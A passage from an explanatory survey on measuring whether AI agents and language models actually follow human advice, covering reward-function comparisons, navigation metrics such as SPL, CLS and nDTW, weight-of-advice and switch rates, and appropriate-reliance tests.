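A preference tree has the same weakness. If none of the sampled images shows the situation the adviser cares about, the trees can match while the agent's reward is badly wrong there. Sampling more widely doesn't entirely solve this. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that EPIC evaluates learned rewards on transitions unlike those in their training data, where their values can be inaccurate.

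Gleave and colleagues prove that a small distance limits how much return an agent can lose by training on the wrong reward, but the limit can be very loose. It equals the distance times 16K/(1 − γ) times the overall size of the reward, where K is larger when the sample covers the agent's likely movements poorly. For a grid with nine cells and five actions, sampled uniformly, K can be as high as 405. With γ = 0.99, the multiplier is then 648,000 before counting the size of the reward. In practice, the distance seems more useful for predicting which learned rewards will work than as a guarantee.

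### Rewards as readable rules

Bewley and Lecue (2022), in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, learn rewards that people can read, so that an adviser can see what the agent's reward got wrong, which neither a coefficient nor a distance shows. In their trees, which are quite different from preference trees, each branching point is a test, such as whether the distance to the goal is at least 1.16, and each endpoint gives the reward for all situations that reach it. The program learns both the tests and the rewards from people's choices between trajectories.

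Bewley and Lecue surveyed 62 people and collected around 600 choices for each of four tasks. In two of the tasks, agents trained on rewards learned from these choices did almost as well as agents trained on choices from a program that knew the true reward, but in the other two they did not. In one of the failures, a car sometimes reached its goal but at other times only stayed near the horizontal line it had started on.

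The cause was visible in the tree. The first tests were sensible and gave the highest reward for being close to the goal. But later tests penalised leaving a narrow band around the starting line, and some rewarded facing away from the goal. The car always started facing right, so in most of the successful trajectories that people saw, the goal was on the right and the car drove straight ahead. The program had wrongly inferred that staying in the band was part of what people liked.

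Presumably nobody taking the survey wanted the car to stay in a band. Checking the pairs they had judged might not have exposed the problem, because staying in the band coincided with success in so many of them. The tree showed the mistake as a rule that a person could reject.

In another experiment, one person made about 600 choices while an agent was learning to land a spacecraft. The first tree rewarded being near the ground at any speed, and the agent crashed. When the researchers spread the same number of choices over more of the training, the tree rewarded a slow descent and the agent landed softly.

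In these experiments the preferences were the only source of reward, so no separate task reward could override them. The trees show whether the program learned the advice correctly, while Verma and colleagues studied what happened to the advice afterwards. But a similar tree fitted to the humanoid's combined reward might show whether that reward favours bending or speed. The tree would only approximate the reward, so someone would also have to check how well it fitted.

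### When the policy differs from the reward

All of these methods examine a reward function, but an agent acts according to its policy, which can be good even when the reward learned with it is poor. In two of Gleave and colleagues' tests, a program learned a reward and a policy together. The policies had returns of −5.4 and −5.1, about as good as policies trained on the true reward. The learned rewards were far from the true one, and new agents trained on them from scratch had returns of only −27.3 and −30.7. Someone who checked only the rewards would have concluded that both original agents were poor.

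An agent may also fail to learn what its reward favours, like the robot that gets stuck on the longer route. When the weights are learned, the reward changes during training, so the final version may not be the one that shaped most of the agent's behaviour. Verma and colleagues' method can produce a tree at any point in training, and a series of trees would show when the ranking changed.

Researchers can compare a person's preferences directly with a language model's policy, because the model assigns a probability to every possible output. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) checks how often models trained on preferences give the preferred of two outputs the higher probability. Most of the leading models at the time did so for less than 60% of pairs in common datasets, where guessing would give 50%. The paper attributes this partly to a popular training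 objective that is poorly suited to correcting even mild ranking errors in the starting model. Training on someone's preferences is therefore not good evidence that a model ranks outputs as they would. However, a low figure does not prove that the preferences had no influence. To test for influence, researchers would also have to measure the same model on the same pairs before preference training.

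## Comparing the agent's actions with the advice

Many advisers cannot inspect an agent's reward function or policy, but they usually have some record of what it did. Comparing that record with the advice is the most direct way to check whether the agent's actions conformed to it. The comparison takes little effort because it doesn't involve changing the agent or its input, but without such a change it is weak evidence that the advice influenced the agent.

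### Agreement rates

The simplest measure is the agreement rate, the share of advised decisions on which the agent did what the adviser suggested. Suppose staff advise the delivery robot at 100 junctions, with "left" at 80 of them and "right" at 20, and the robot complies at 84. That looks high. But a robot that turned left 80% of the time at random, without hearing any advice, would comply at about 68 junctions, because 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. A corrected rate takes this into account:

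(A − E) / (1 − E),

where A is the observed agreement and E is the agreement expected without advice. The result is 0 if the agent agrees no more often than expected and 1 if it always agrees. Here it is (0.84 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.5. Statisticians use a formula of the same form, Cohen's kappa, for the agreement between two people who label the same items.

E is hard to estimate. The calculation above assumes that the robot's own choices don't depend on the situation, but staff presumably say "left" when the left corridor is clear, and a robot with a camera may prefer clear corridors too. If this robot would have gone the advised way at 84 junctions anyway, the corrected rate is 0. Records of the same junctions on days without advice would give a better estimate of E, though staff may give advice mainly on difficult days.

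The rate also depends on what counts as a decision. If staff tell the robot to "keep going" at ten points along a corridor with no exits, then to turn left at the end, and it turns right, it has still complied with 10 of the 11 instructions.

### Measuring the route as well as the destination

Some of the most careful measures of agreement come from research on agents that follow directions through simulated buildings. In Room-to-Room (R2R), a widely used test, people describe a given route in words, and the agent succeeds if it stops within 3 metres of the end. The directions specify the destination, so they partly define the task. But the success rate doesn't depend on how the agent gets there, so for scoring purposes the directions for the rest of the route are advice.

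Success weighted by path length (SPL), a common refinement of task success, can score an agent higher for ignoring the advice than for following it. A successful run scores the length of the shortest path to the goal divided by the length of the agent's own path. Jain, Magalhaes and colleagues (2019), in *Stay on the Path*, show a winding route on which an agent that heads straight for the goal gets a perfect SPL of 1, while one that keeps close to the described route gets 0.17. They point out that in a search-and-rescue mission the direct path could take a robot into an area with a greater danger of collapse.

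This problem was hidden in R2R because all its routes are shortest paths. As Jain and colleagues put it, an agent trained only to reach the goal may "incidentally appear to be conforming to the instructions". They therefore made a harder test, Room-for-Room (R4R), by joining pairs of routes and their descriptions. The average route in R4R is about 20 metres long, while the shortest path from start to goal averages about 10.

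They also proposed a new measure, coverage weighted by length score (CLS). Its first part, coverage, is the average over all points *r* on the advised route of

exp(−d(r)/t),

where d(r) is the distance from *r* to the nearest point on the agent's path and *t* is the success threshold. Its second part compares path lengths. If the agent covers 60% of the route, its path should be about 60% as long, so the expected length E is the coverage times the length of the advised route. With L as the length of the agent's path, the length score is

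E / (E + |E − L|),

and CLS is the coverage times the length score.

Suppose a robot crosses an open hall, and the distance threshold is 3 metres. The advised route runs along two sides of the hall, through (0,0), (3,0), (6,0), (6,3) and (6,6). The robot instead cuts through (0,0), (3,3) and (6,6). It succeeds in reaching the goal and takes the shortest path, so its SPL is 1. The five advised points lie 0, 3, 4.24, 3 and 0 metres from the nearest recorded point on its path, which gives a coverage of 0.60. The expected length is 7.15 metres and the actual length is 8.49, so the length score is 0.84. CLS is therefore about 0.50.

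### Taking order into account

CLS ignores the order in which the agent visits places. *General Evaluation for Instruction Conditioned Navigation using Dynamic Time Warping* (Ilharco, Jain and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a robot that has to pick up a newspaper at the front door, leave it in a bedroom and return to where it started. A robot that makes the trip in reverse gets the same CLS, although it reaches the bedroom before it has the newspaper.

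Their alternative, normalised dynamic time warping (nDTW), lines up the two paths from start to finish. Every point on each path has at least one partner on the other, the starts and ends are partners, and the pairing never goes backwards. Among all such pairings, the program finds the one with the smallest total distance D. The score is

nDTW = exp(−D / (n · t)),

where *n* is the number of points on the advised route. In the hall, the best pairing matches the robot's middle point with the three middle points of the advised route, at distances of 3, 4.24 and 3 metres. D is 10.24, and nDTW is exp(−10.24/15), or about 0.51. The success-weighted form, SDTW, equals nDTW if the agent succeeds and 0 if it fails.

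The table compares four ways of crossing the hall.

| Robot's path | Success | SPL | CLS | nDTW | SDTW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advised route | yes | 0.71 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Straight across | yes | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Along the other two sides | yes | 0.71 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Advised route, stopping at (6,0) | no | 0 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0 |

The robot that stops at (6,0) followed the advice exactly for half the route, and its nDTW is slightly higher than that of the robot that cut across. Its SDTW is zero because it did not reach the goal. Ilharco and colleagues recommend SDTW as the single summary measure, which makes sense for ranking navigation systems, but someone measuring conformance should look at nDTW separately from success.

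To test whether nDTW matches human judgement, nine people looked at sets of five simulated paths and said which they would prefer a robot to take if they had told it to follow a given reference path. The nDTW ranking was closer than the CLS ranking to the human one in 162 sets, and further from it in 46. So nDTW captures fairly well what people mean by keeping to a route, at least when they see the paths drawn on a plan.

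nDTW can change with the density of the points, although they also describe it as insensitive to density. D grows with the number of points recorded on the agent's path, while the formula divides only by the number on the advised route. If the robot that cuts across the hall reports nine evenly spaced positions instead of three, its nDTW falls from 0.51 to 0.36 and its CLS rises from 0.50 to 0.59, even though its movement hasn't changed. Scores are comparable only when the agents' positions are recorded at similar intervals.

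Both forms are still in use. *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2026) includes nDTW and SDTW among its measures, and *Data-Centric Recursive Self-Improvement for Navigation via Policy-Synchronized Language-Action Dual Bootstrapping* (2026) uses nDTW with the same 3-metre threshold.

### What a route score should be compared with

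A route score, like an agreement rate, needs to be compared with a floor, the score an agent can get without following the advice. In the hall, even the robot that went round the wrong two sides got 0.32, so a score of 0.5 doesn't mean that the agent followed half the advice.

*Room-Across-Room* (Ku, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) provides useful scores for comparison. On R2R, in buildings the agents had not trained in, a random walk averaged an nDTW of 27.6 out of 100. A simple program that was given the correct first step and then went straight on scored 52.6. The best trained agent, which received the full directions, scored 52.3. The given first step was an unfair advantage, and the simple program reached the goal less often than the trained agent (27% against 38%). Still, a score in the low fifties on R2R is poor evidence that an agent followed anything beyond the first few words.

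The researchers then built a new test, called RxR, with more varied and less direct routes, which people described aloud while moving along them. On this test, the simple program scored only 25.9. An agent trained and tested without directions scored 16.5, and a similar agent with English directions scored 38.6.

The agent's score should also be compared with the score people achieve. People who followed the English directions reached the goal in 90% of cases but had an average nDTW of only 77.7, partly because directions can have several correct interpretations. This figure is probably too high, because the researchers replaced some failed human attempts with successful ones. The agent without directions scored 16.5 and the agent with directions scored 38.6, which closes (38.6 − 16.5)/(77.7 − 16.5), or about 36%, of the gap to the human score.

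The R4R results show that a score can be misleading without a baseline. A random walk had an average CLS of 22.3. An agent rewarded only for reaching the goal scored 20.4, and one also rewarded for keeping to the route scored 34.6. When Jain and colleagues removed the directions from the second agent, it still scored 23.0, which is higher than the first agent scored with directions.

### Advice that names no route

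Much advice doesn't specify a path to compare the agent's actions with. Polezhaev and colleagues study language-model agents that can ask for advice while they search the web to answer a question or deal with a simulated customer. The advice again comes from a trained model, not a person. They classify it as followed, partially followed, ignored or unobservable, and report that the agents followed most of it exactly or in part.

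"Unobservable" presumably means that an evaluator can't tell from the record whether the agent took the advice. "Keep the refund policy in mind" may not lead to any particular action, and "If the customer objects, offer a voucher" leads to none if the customer never objects. How an evaluator counts such cases can considerably change the measured rate of following advice. Suppose an agent follows 50 of 100 pieces of advice and ignores 20, and the other 30 are unobservable. The rate is 50% if those 30 count as not followed and 71% if they are left out. The true rate could be anywhere from 50% to 80%, so it is best to report the unobservable share separately.

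The paper's examples show that language-model agents can also follow advice without succeeding. One task asked for the exact title of a 2019 paper. In one run, the agent had already found the title when the trained adviser told it to answer, and it answered correctly. In another run, the agent had the same evidence, but an adviser without the special training told it to verify an author's affiliation first. The agent spent the rest of its budget trying to resolve a supposed mismatch and never submitted a valid title. Someone labelling these runs would probably mark the advice as followed in both.

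Polezhaev and colleagues also compare runs in which the agent received advice with runs on the same tasks without an adviser. The advised runs succeeded more often in all six combinations of agent and task. They call this comparison descriptive and not causal, because the agent decides when to ask. For example, in their instructions for one set of tasks, they suggest that the agent ask when stuck or to verify an answer before giving it. An agent that asks in order to verify may already have the right answer, and its success would make the advice look more helpful than it was. Comparing runs in which the agent followed advice with runs in which it ignored advice would have a similar problem, since an agent may mostly follow advice that fits what it already planned to do.

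### Who assigns the labels

Polezhaev and colleagues don't say whether people or a model assigned the four labels, or how often two labellers would agree. No published test seems to measure how reliably either can label an agent's use of advice, so these labels deserve some caution.

One of their examples shows how labellers could disagree. A customer wanted to change a delivery address and swap a watch. The adviser told the agent to make both changes in a single call. The agent instead changed the address and then the watch in two steps, and both changes went through. A labeller who goes by the purpose of the advice would mark it as followed, while one who goes by the wording might mark it as partially followed.

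Some precautions are fairly easy. Two people can label the same runs independently and measure their agreement using the corrected rate above. They should not know whether a run succeeded, since success could make them more likely to mark the advice as "followed". An evaluator can also mix in advice from other runs of the same task, without telling the labellers which advice the agent received. If they mark 40% of the advice it never received as "followed", a rate of 60% for the real advice is much weaker evidence that the agent used it.

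### Advice with several parts

A single label also doesn't show which part of the advice the agent followed. In *Sub-Instruction Aware Vision-and-Language Navigation*, Hong, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2020) used grammar-based rules to split the human-written directions in R2R into an average of 3.6 parts each. Paid annotators then matched each part with a stretch of the route, so the researchers could calculate nDTW for each part.

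For one agent, directions like "go into the bedroom" and "exit the bedroom" had an average nDTW of 0.73, compared with 0.43 for "Walk past the sink, fridge, oven". The researchers conclude that the agent coped better with simple actions than with directions that mention specific objects or depend on finishing another action first. But the score the agent would get without advice may also differ between directions. For example, an agent that starts in a bedroom with one door will probably leave through that door even without advice.

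Someone also has to decide when the agent has finished one part and started the next. Hong and colleagues trained their agents to decide this as they moved. When the best agent signalled that a part was finished, it was right about 81% of the time, but it signalled at only 21% of the points where it should have. A person with the full recording would presumably do better, though Hong and colleagues didn't test this.

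The parts of a piece of advice can also depend on each other. If the staff member says "take the left corridor and slow down at the door" and the robot goes right, it never reaches the door. The second part is better labelled "unobservable" than "ignored", because "ignored" would count the same departure twice. Reporting each part separately is usually more useful than averaging them, because an average can hide the part that matters most to a safety reviewer.

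### Matching advice without using it

Hong and colleagues show an agent that was told to leave a bathroom and wait on the carpet in the room to the left. It failed to follow the directions but stopped within 3 metres of the target by chance, so it counted as a success. Comparing the agent's route with the advised one can expose this failure, but even an agent that takes the whole advised route may not have used the advice. The adviser and the agent may have noticed the same obstacle, or the adviser may have guessed what the agent was about to do.

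An action that matches the advice is stronger evidence of influence when it goes against the agent's habits. Of the two models that Polezhaev and colleagues examined, the larger tended to keep searching after it had enough evidence, and the smaller tended to stop too early. If the larger model stops and answers when advised to, that is somewhat better evidence that the advice mattered than if it searches again when advised to, which is weak evidence. Even so, it might have been about to stop anyway.

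Mistakes in the advice can be even more revealing. In another of their examples, a customer wanted a refund for a damaged bicycle, and the agent had found that the customer paid with a Mastercard ending in 8484. An adviser without the special training told it to refund a Visa ending in 6791. The agent used the Visa, and the return was rejected. It probably would not have chosen that card without the advice.

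Good advice rarely produces such clear evidence, because a competent agent might well have taken the same actions without it. To find out whether good advice had any influence, an experimenter has to intervene, for instance by continuing the same run with and without the advice or by swapping the advised directions at a fork in the route.

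## Measuring partial acceptance, and telling rejection from neglect

One way to intervene is to ask for a judgement before and after giving the advice, which measures partial acceptance. Psychologists have long used this procedure to study how people take advice, and researchers now apply it to language models. If an agent keeps its first answer, the measurement is the same whether it rejected the advice or neglected it, so telling those apart requires a further test.

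### The judge-advisor experiment

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on computer advice in pathology, credits the procedure to Sniezek and Buckley (1995). They called it the judge-advisor system, where the judge is whoever makes the decision. Yaniv (2004) ran a typical version in *Receiving Other People's Advice*. He asked 30 students for the dates of 15 historical events, such as the opening of the Suez Canal. He then showed them each question again, with their own first estimate and another student's, and asked for a final estimate. The computer picked the advice at random from 50 estimates that students had given in an earlier study. Accurate final estimates earned a small bonus, so the students had a reason to take the advice seriously.

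The usual measure is the weight of advice, which Niszczota and Abbas (2023), in *GPT has become financially literate*, credit to Harvey and Fischer (1997):

weight of advice = (final − first) / (advice − first).

Suppose the delivery robot estimates that a trip will take 100 seconds, a porter tells it 140, and it revises its estimate to 110. It has moved 10 of the 40 seconds towards the advice, so the weight is 0.25. The weight would be 0 if the robot had kept its first estimate and 1 if it had adopted the porter's.

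Yaniv's students gave the advice an average weight of 0.27, and 28 of the 30 averaged below 0.5. Himmelstein (2022) puts the usual average for people at 0.2 to 0.3, and a more recent meta-analysis that Niszczota and Abbas cite found 0.39.

A low weight isn't necessarily a mistake. If the errors of the judge and the adviser are independent and neither tends to guess too high or too low, the most accurate weight is

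σ₁² / (σ₁² + σ₂²),

where σ₁ is the typical size (standard deviation) of the judge's errors and σ₂ that of the adviser's. If the two are equally accurate, the best weight is 0.5. If the porter's errors are half the size of the robot's, it is 0.8, and if they are twice the size, it is 0.2. Students advised by fellow students should have averaged about 0.5, and Yaniv indeed found that the advice made them more accurate but not as accurate as it could have. For a robot that has timed a thousand trips, 0.2 might be too much.

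### Where the weight misleads

The formula divides by zero when the advice equals the first judgement. This happens most often when the agent and the adviser are both good, because then they tend to agree. Researchers usually drop these cases, so the average weight covers only the cases where the two disagreed.

The weight is also unreliable when the advice is close to the first estimate. If the robot first says 100 and the porter says 102, a final estimate of 106 gives a weight of 3, and a final estimate of 98 gives −1. The robot may only have been recalculating, but a few such values can dominate an average. Such values were rare in Yaniv's experiment, where over 95% of the final estimates fell between the first estimate and the advice.

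*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) deals with this by excluding gaps below five units and moving any weight outside the range from 0 to 1 to the nearer end. Niszczota and Abbas also move outlying values in. Changing negative weights to 0 makes an agent that does the opposite of what it is told, like the ones Hu and colleagues trained with reversed advice, look the same as one that ignores advice. It is safer to report how many weights fell below 0 and how many above 1 before moving them.

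The average weight on advice can also differ from almost every individual's weight. Soll and Larrick (2009) note that people revising an estimate either choose between their own number and the advice or average the two. Himmelstein summarises their finding by saying that the weights typically cluster at 0, at 1 and somewhere in between. An average of 0.5 may therefore come from ten robots that each moved halfway to the porter's estimate, or from five that adopted it and five that kept their own.

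Niszczota and Abbas's own experiment seems to be such a case. They gave people a savings problem, then showed them the average answer from GPT-3.5, an early language model. The mean weight was 0.65, with a standard deviation of 0.438. For values between 0 and 1 with that mean, the standard deviation can't exceed √(0.65 × 0.35), or about 0.477, which it reaches only if everyone is at 0 or 1. Most people must therefore have been near 0 or 1, although some were there because the researchers had moved values outside that range to its nearest end. It would be misleading to conclude from the mean that people typically moved two-thirds of the way to the advice.

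The simplest remedy is to report how often the agent declined the advice, adopted it or compromised, and to average only the compromises. Himmelstein models these as separate outcomes, each with its own probability. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* also fits a single weight to all rounds at once, which gives more influence to rounds with large gaps. This reduces the problem with small gaps, but you still can't tell from one number whether the agent chose between the two estimates or averaged them. The fitted weight may also understate how readily the agent takes ordinary advice, since Yaniv found that people gave less weight to advice further from their own estimate.

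### Weight and closeness

Without a first judgement, a tester can measure only how close the final judgement is to the advice. Suppose the porter says 140 and two robots both finish at 135, equally close to the advice. One started at 100 and has a weight of 0.875, while the other started at 135 and has a weight of 0.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, measured both. They asked people to predict New York apartment prices with the help of a statistical model. In a pilot, each person predicted a price, saw the model's prediction and revised their own before moving on to the next apartment. People who could see how a simple model worked made first predictions that were closer to the model's, even before seeing its answers, probably because they had learned its formula from earlier apartments. The model had influenced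 these first predictions, but the weight of advice is calculated as if they were independent of it.

In the full experiment, with 1,000 new participants, the researchers therefore collected all twelve first predictions before mentioning the model. They found no significant difference in the weight participants gave to a simple model with visible workings and a complex model with hidden ones, or to the complex model and the same predictions labelled as a human expert's. The pilot's problem would also affect a learned agent that remembers earlier advice. The adviser may already have shaped the agent's first judgement on a new task, so that judgement can't serve as a no-advice baseline.

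Their formula differs from the one above in using the absolute values of the two differences. If the robot moves from 100 to 90 after the porter says 140, the signed weight is −0.25, but their formula gives 0.25, the same as if the robot had moved to 110.

Some experiments with language models skip the first judgement. Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha (2025), in *Human aversion?*, had GPT-4 combine two predictions into one, with labels saying whether each came from a person or a machine-learning model. They defined the weight on one prediction as

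distance to the other prediction / (distance to this one + distance to the other).

When both sources had large errors, the label "human" lowered this weight by about 1.5 percentage points compared with an unidentified source, while the machine label made no significant difference. The researchers controlled for each source's previous error, so the label effect is informative. But the weight measures only how close GPT-4's prediction is to the person's relative to the machine's. If a person predicts 100, a machine predicts 130 and GPT-4 predicts 120, the person's weight is 10/30, or 0.33, even if GPT-4 would have predicted 120 without seeing either number.

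### Switch rates and shifts in probability

Much advice concerns a choice between discrete options, such as which way a robot should turn at a junction. The counterpart of the weight is then the switch rate, the share of cases in which the agent changes its answer after the advice. To measure acceptance, a tester should count only cases where the advice differed from the agent's first answer and, if there are more than two options, only switches to the advised one.

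Agents also change their answers without advice, so the switch rate needs a baseline. If the robot switches from right to left at 30 of 100 junctions after hearing "left", and at 12 of 100 when someone just asks it again, the advice accounts for about 18 of the 30 switches.

A switch rate misses influence that is too weak to change the choice, such as the small bonus that the shorter corridor outweighed. A tester who can read the policy's probabilities can detect this influence as a shift in the probability of the advised action. Suppose the robot's probability of going left rises from 0.1 to 0.4 after the advice. The rise of 0.3 is one third of the 0.9 needed to reach certainty, and this proportion is the closest equivalent to the weight of advice. If the robot always takes the likelier action, it goes right both before and after the advice, so its switch rate is zero.

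Researchers often measure the shift in log-odds instead, where the log-odds of an action with probability *p* are ln(p / (1 − p)). In the example, the log-odds rise from −2.2 to −0.4, a shift of 1.8. Without access to the probabilities, a tester has to run the agent many times and count how often it takes the action.

### Language models as the judge

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) mainly tested Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, on 2,000 questions that asked which of two latitudes was correct for a city. After the model answered, they gave it the answer of "another LLM" and that adviser's stated accuracy, from 50% to 100%. The researchers invented the adviser and made its answer agree with the model's first answer, contradict it, or be blank. They also either left the model's first answer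 visible or replaced it with "xx".

When the model could not see its first answer, it switched 85.0% of the time after contradictory advice. The published averages imply that it switched about 12% of the time after blank advice, so the advice accounts for most of the switching. When the model could see its first answer, it switched only 39.2% of the time after contradictory advice and never after blank advice.

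The same advice therefore looks more than twice as influential if the tester hides the first answer. Kumaran and colleagues found that the effect disappeared when they attributed the visible answer to a different model, which suggests that the model specifically favours its own earlier answers. To learn how an agent will treat advice in normal use, a tester should keep visible whatever the agent would normally see. Human subjects usually remember their first answer, so only the visible condition resembles the experiments with people.

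In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) varied the supposed source of the advice. They gave four language models 300 yes-or-no questions from each of three datasets. In some prompts, they added that one, three, five or nine friends, experts or other language models had all given a certain answer. These advisers were also invented, and the answer was right half the time, regardless of the supposed source.

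On questions about a short passage, the models followed a wrong answer in 36.5% of cases when it was credited to nine "experts", and in 16.0% when it was credited to nine language models. Without advice, they got 10% to 12% of these questions wrong. The expert label therefore added about 25 percentage points of error, while the language model label added only about five. Advice credited to "friends" had about the same effect as advice credited to other models.

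For one of the four models, Llama 3.3 70B, Bajaj and Tiganj also measured probabilities. Nine wrong experts shifted the log-odds towards their answer by 7.97 on average, and nine wrong friends shifted them by 2.31. The friends' shift multiplies the odds of the wrong answer by about ten. But if the model started out 1,000 to 1 in favour of the right answer, it would still give the right answer, and a switch rate would not reflect the friends' influence.

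In a second experiment, a human and a language model gave opposite answers to the models being tested. When the human was an expert, the tested models changed their answer on only 7% of the passage questions. There were only two possible answers, so one adviser always supported the model's earlier answer, and the low rate therefore doesn't show that the models neglected the expert. When they did switch, they moved to the expert's answer 91% of the time, compared with 40% when the human was a friend.

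It is unclear how far these results apply to real human advisers. Calling an adviser human did not make the models more receptive in either study. Feng and colleagues found a slightly negative effect, and Bajaj and Tiganj found that advice attributed to "friends" had no more influence than advice attributed to other models. Calling the adviser an expert made a large difference. A porter's advice might therefore get more or less weight than the same words from a model, depending on how the prompt describes the porter. The advice in these studies also came as one-line summaries, without the reasons and answers to questions that real advisers give.

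### What an unchanged answer can mean

A tester can separate rejection from neglect by varying the quality of the advice and checking whether the agent accepts good advice more often than bad. If it does, it must be responding to the advice. If it keeps its first answer equally often either way, its refusals are not evidence that it considered the advice.

The comparison should include only cases where the advice contradicts the agent's first answer. Suppose a robot ignores all advice and picks the better of two corridors 80% of the time. Its choices match good advice 80% of the time and bad advice only 20% of the time, so it appears to tell good advice from bad even though it ignores both. With two options, removing the cases of agreement leaves good advice where the first answer was wrong and bad advice where it was right. In either case the agent can switch or keep its first answer, which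 gives four outcomes.

| | Agent accepts the advice | Agent keeps its first answer |
|---|---|---|
| Good advice, first answer wrong | The advice corrects a mistake | The agent misses a correction |
| Bad advice, first answer right | The advice causes a mistake | The agent avoids a mistake |

Max Schemmer and colleagues developed this scheme for people who receive advice from AI systems, and called it "appropriate reliance". They calculate one rate for each row. Relative AI reliance is the share of good advice in the first row that the person accepts, and relative self-reliance is the share of cases in the second row in which the person keeps the right answer. The arithmetic is the same when a person advises a machine.

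The rates should stay separate, because a combined score depends on how much of the advice is good. The table shows four imaginary robots in cases where either the robot's first answer or the advice is right.

| Robot | Accepts good advice | Accepts bad advice | Right when half the advice is good | Right when 80% is good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores advice | 0% | 0% | 50% | 20% |
| Accepts all advice | 100% | 100% | 50% | 80% |
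| Accepts at random | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Weighs advice | 90% | 10% | 90% | 90% |

The robot that accepts all advice does nearly as well as the one that weighs it, as long as the adviser is usually right. Only the gap between the two acceptance rates distinguishes the robot that weighs advice from the other three. The gap is 80 percentage points for that robot and zero for the others.

This test describes an agent's general behaviour, so it can't show why the agent refused a particular piece of advice, but it can help estimate how likely the refusal was to be a real rejection. Suppose a robot accepts 90% of good advice and no bad advice, and never misjudges advice that it considers. Then it must have neglected the 10% of good advice that it refused. If it overlooks bad advice equally often, each refusal of bad advice has a 90% chance of being a real rejection.

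### When the test can't tell

An agent can separate good advice from bad only if it has relevant information, such as its own camera view, the adviser's record or a reason it can check. Suppose the right corridor ends at a lift that is broken today, and the robot cannot detect this from the junction. The advice "go left" is good today and bad on other days, but it sounds the same each time, so even a robot that considers it carefully will accept it equally often on both kinds of day. Equal acceptance is evidence of a failure only if the agent had information that could distinguish the two.

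Kumaran and colleagues supplied such a cue by telling Gemma 3 how accurate the adviser was. The model changed its answer more often when the stated accuracy was higher, whether or not it could see that answer. So it was not neglecting the advice, and when it kept its answer, it did so at least partly because it had taken the adviser's reliability into account.

An agent that follows no advice is harder to interpret. It may be neglecting the advice, or it may consider each piece and trust its own judgement too much. A tester can offer it advice that is easy to verify and clearly better than what it already knows, such as the code to a locked door. If the agent still does not open the door, then probably either the advice is not reaching it or it cannot act on it.

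Small changes in the agent's behavior can also show that it considered advice it did not follow. For example, the robot might drive up to the left corridor, find it blocked and turn back. A language model's probabilities can show the same thing. When advice agreed with Gemma 3's hidden first answer, the model almost never changed that answer, but its confidence in it rose by about as much as it should have, an effect that the answers alone would not reveal.

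### Accepting too much

Accepting all advice is as much a failure to weigh it as neglecting it is, although advisers are less likely to complain about acceptance. An agent that does whatever it is told has a perfect weight of 1, a high switch rate and, with a good adviser, a good task score, but it will also follow advice that is wrong.

Kumaran and colleagues' results show how far Gemma 3 went in this direction. Let *p* be the model's confidence in its first answer and *a* the adviser's accuracy. After contradictory advice, the probability that the first answer is right becomes

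p(1 − a) / ( p(1 − a) + (1 − p)a ),

which falls below one half only when *p* is less than *a*. The model should therefore switch only if its confidence is lower than the adviser's accuracy.

| Adviser's stated accuracy | Should switch below a confidence of | Switched more often than not below |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.96 |

These figures are for hidden first answers. The prompt stated that the adviser was right half the time, which is no better than a coin flip on a two-way question. The model still usually switched to the adviser's answer when it was 70% confident in its own. Across all accuracies, contradictory advice moved the model's confidence by 2.58 times the calculated amount, while supporting advice moved it by 1.10 times that amount. By the test for neglect, Gemma 3 did not ignore the advice, because its acceptance followed the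 adviser's accuracy, but it accepted far too much.

People have similar trouble rejecting wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people overrode wrong advice from an AI system only 40.0% of the time. When the advice came with explanations, they overrode it no more often (37.7%), although the overall rate of appropriate reliance rose by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. The paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

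*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found a clearer trade-off. Example-based explanations made people accept more good advice than feature-based explanations did. But people who saw examples also stuck to their own correct answers less often than people who saw no explanation. Anyone trying to make a learned agent more responsive to advice should check for the same side effect.

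A direct way to test for indiscriminate acceptance is to give advice that contains no information. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) describes such an experiment on language models that grade other models' answers from 0 to 5. One group of prompts includes a random number below 4, presented as an earlier judge's score, and another group includes no earlier score. Since the random score contains no information about the answer, any average shift towards it is acceptance without regard to the advice's quality. The grading model does not know that the score is random, though, so giving it a little weight would be reasonable.

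On some questions, nobody can say which advice is good. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) study language models as legal decision-makers, using 15 cases on which real appeal court judges disagreed. They argue that a judge must be open to persuasion but should not decide a case on the advocates' skill. The advocates in their experiment are also language models, some typically more convincing than others, and they measure how much the decision depends on which model argues each side.

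Without a right answer to check against, the four outcomes can't be used, and a decision that follows the better advocate is ambiguous, because that advocate may have found stronger legal grounds or may only have written more smoothly. Suttle and Lillis therefore test legal content and rhetorical form separately. The same precaution makes sense for simpler advice. If the good advice is always clear and confident and the bad advice always garbled, an agent could pass by responding to style alone.

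## Running the agent with and without the advice

The most direct way to find out what advice adds is to run the same agent on the same tasks without it, as a no-advice baseline. Suppose the delivery robot reaches its goal in 90 of 100 runs with a porter's advice and in 85 of 100 without it. The advice then added about five deliveries, but someone who saw only the advised runs might credit it with all 90.

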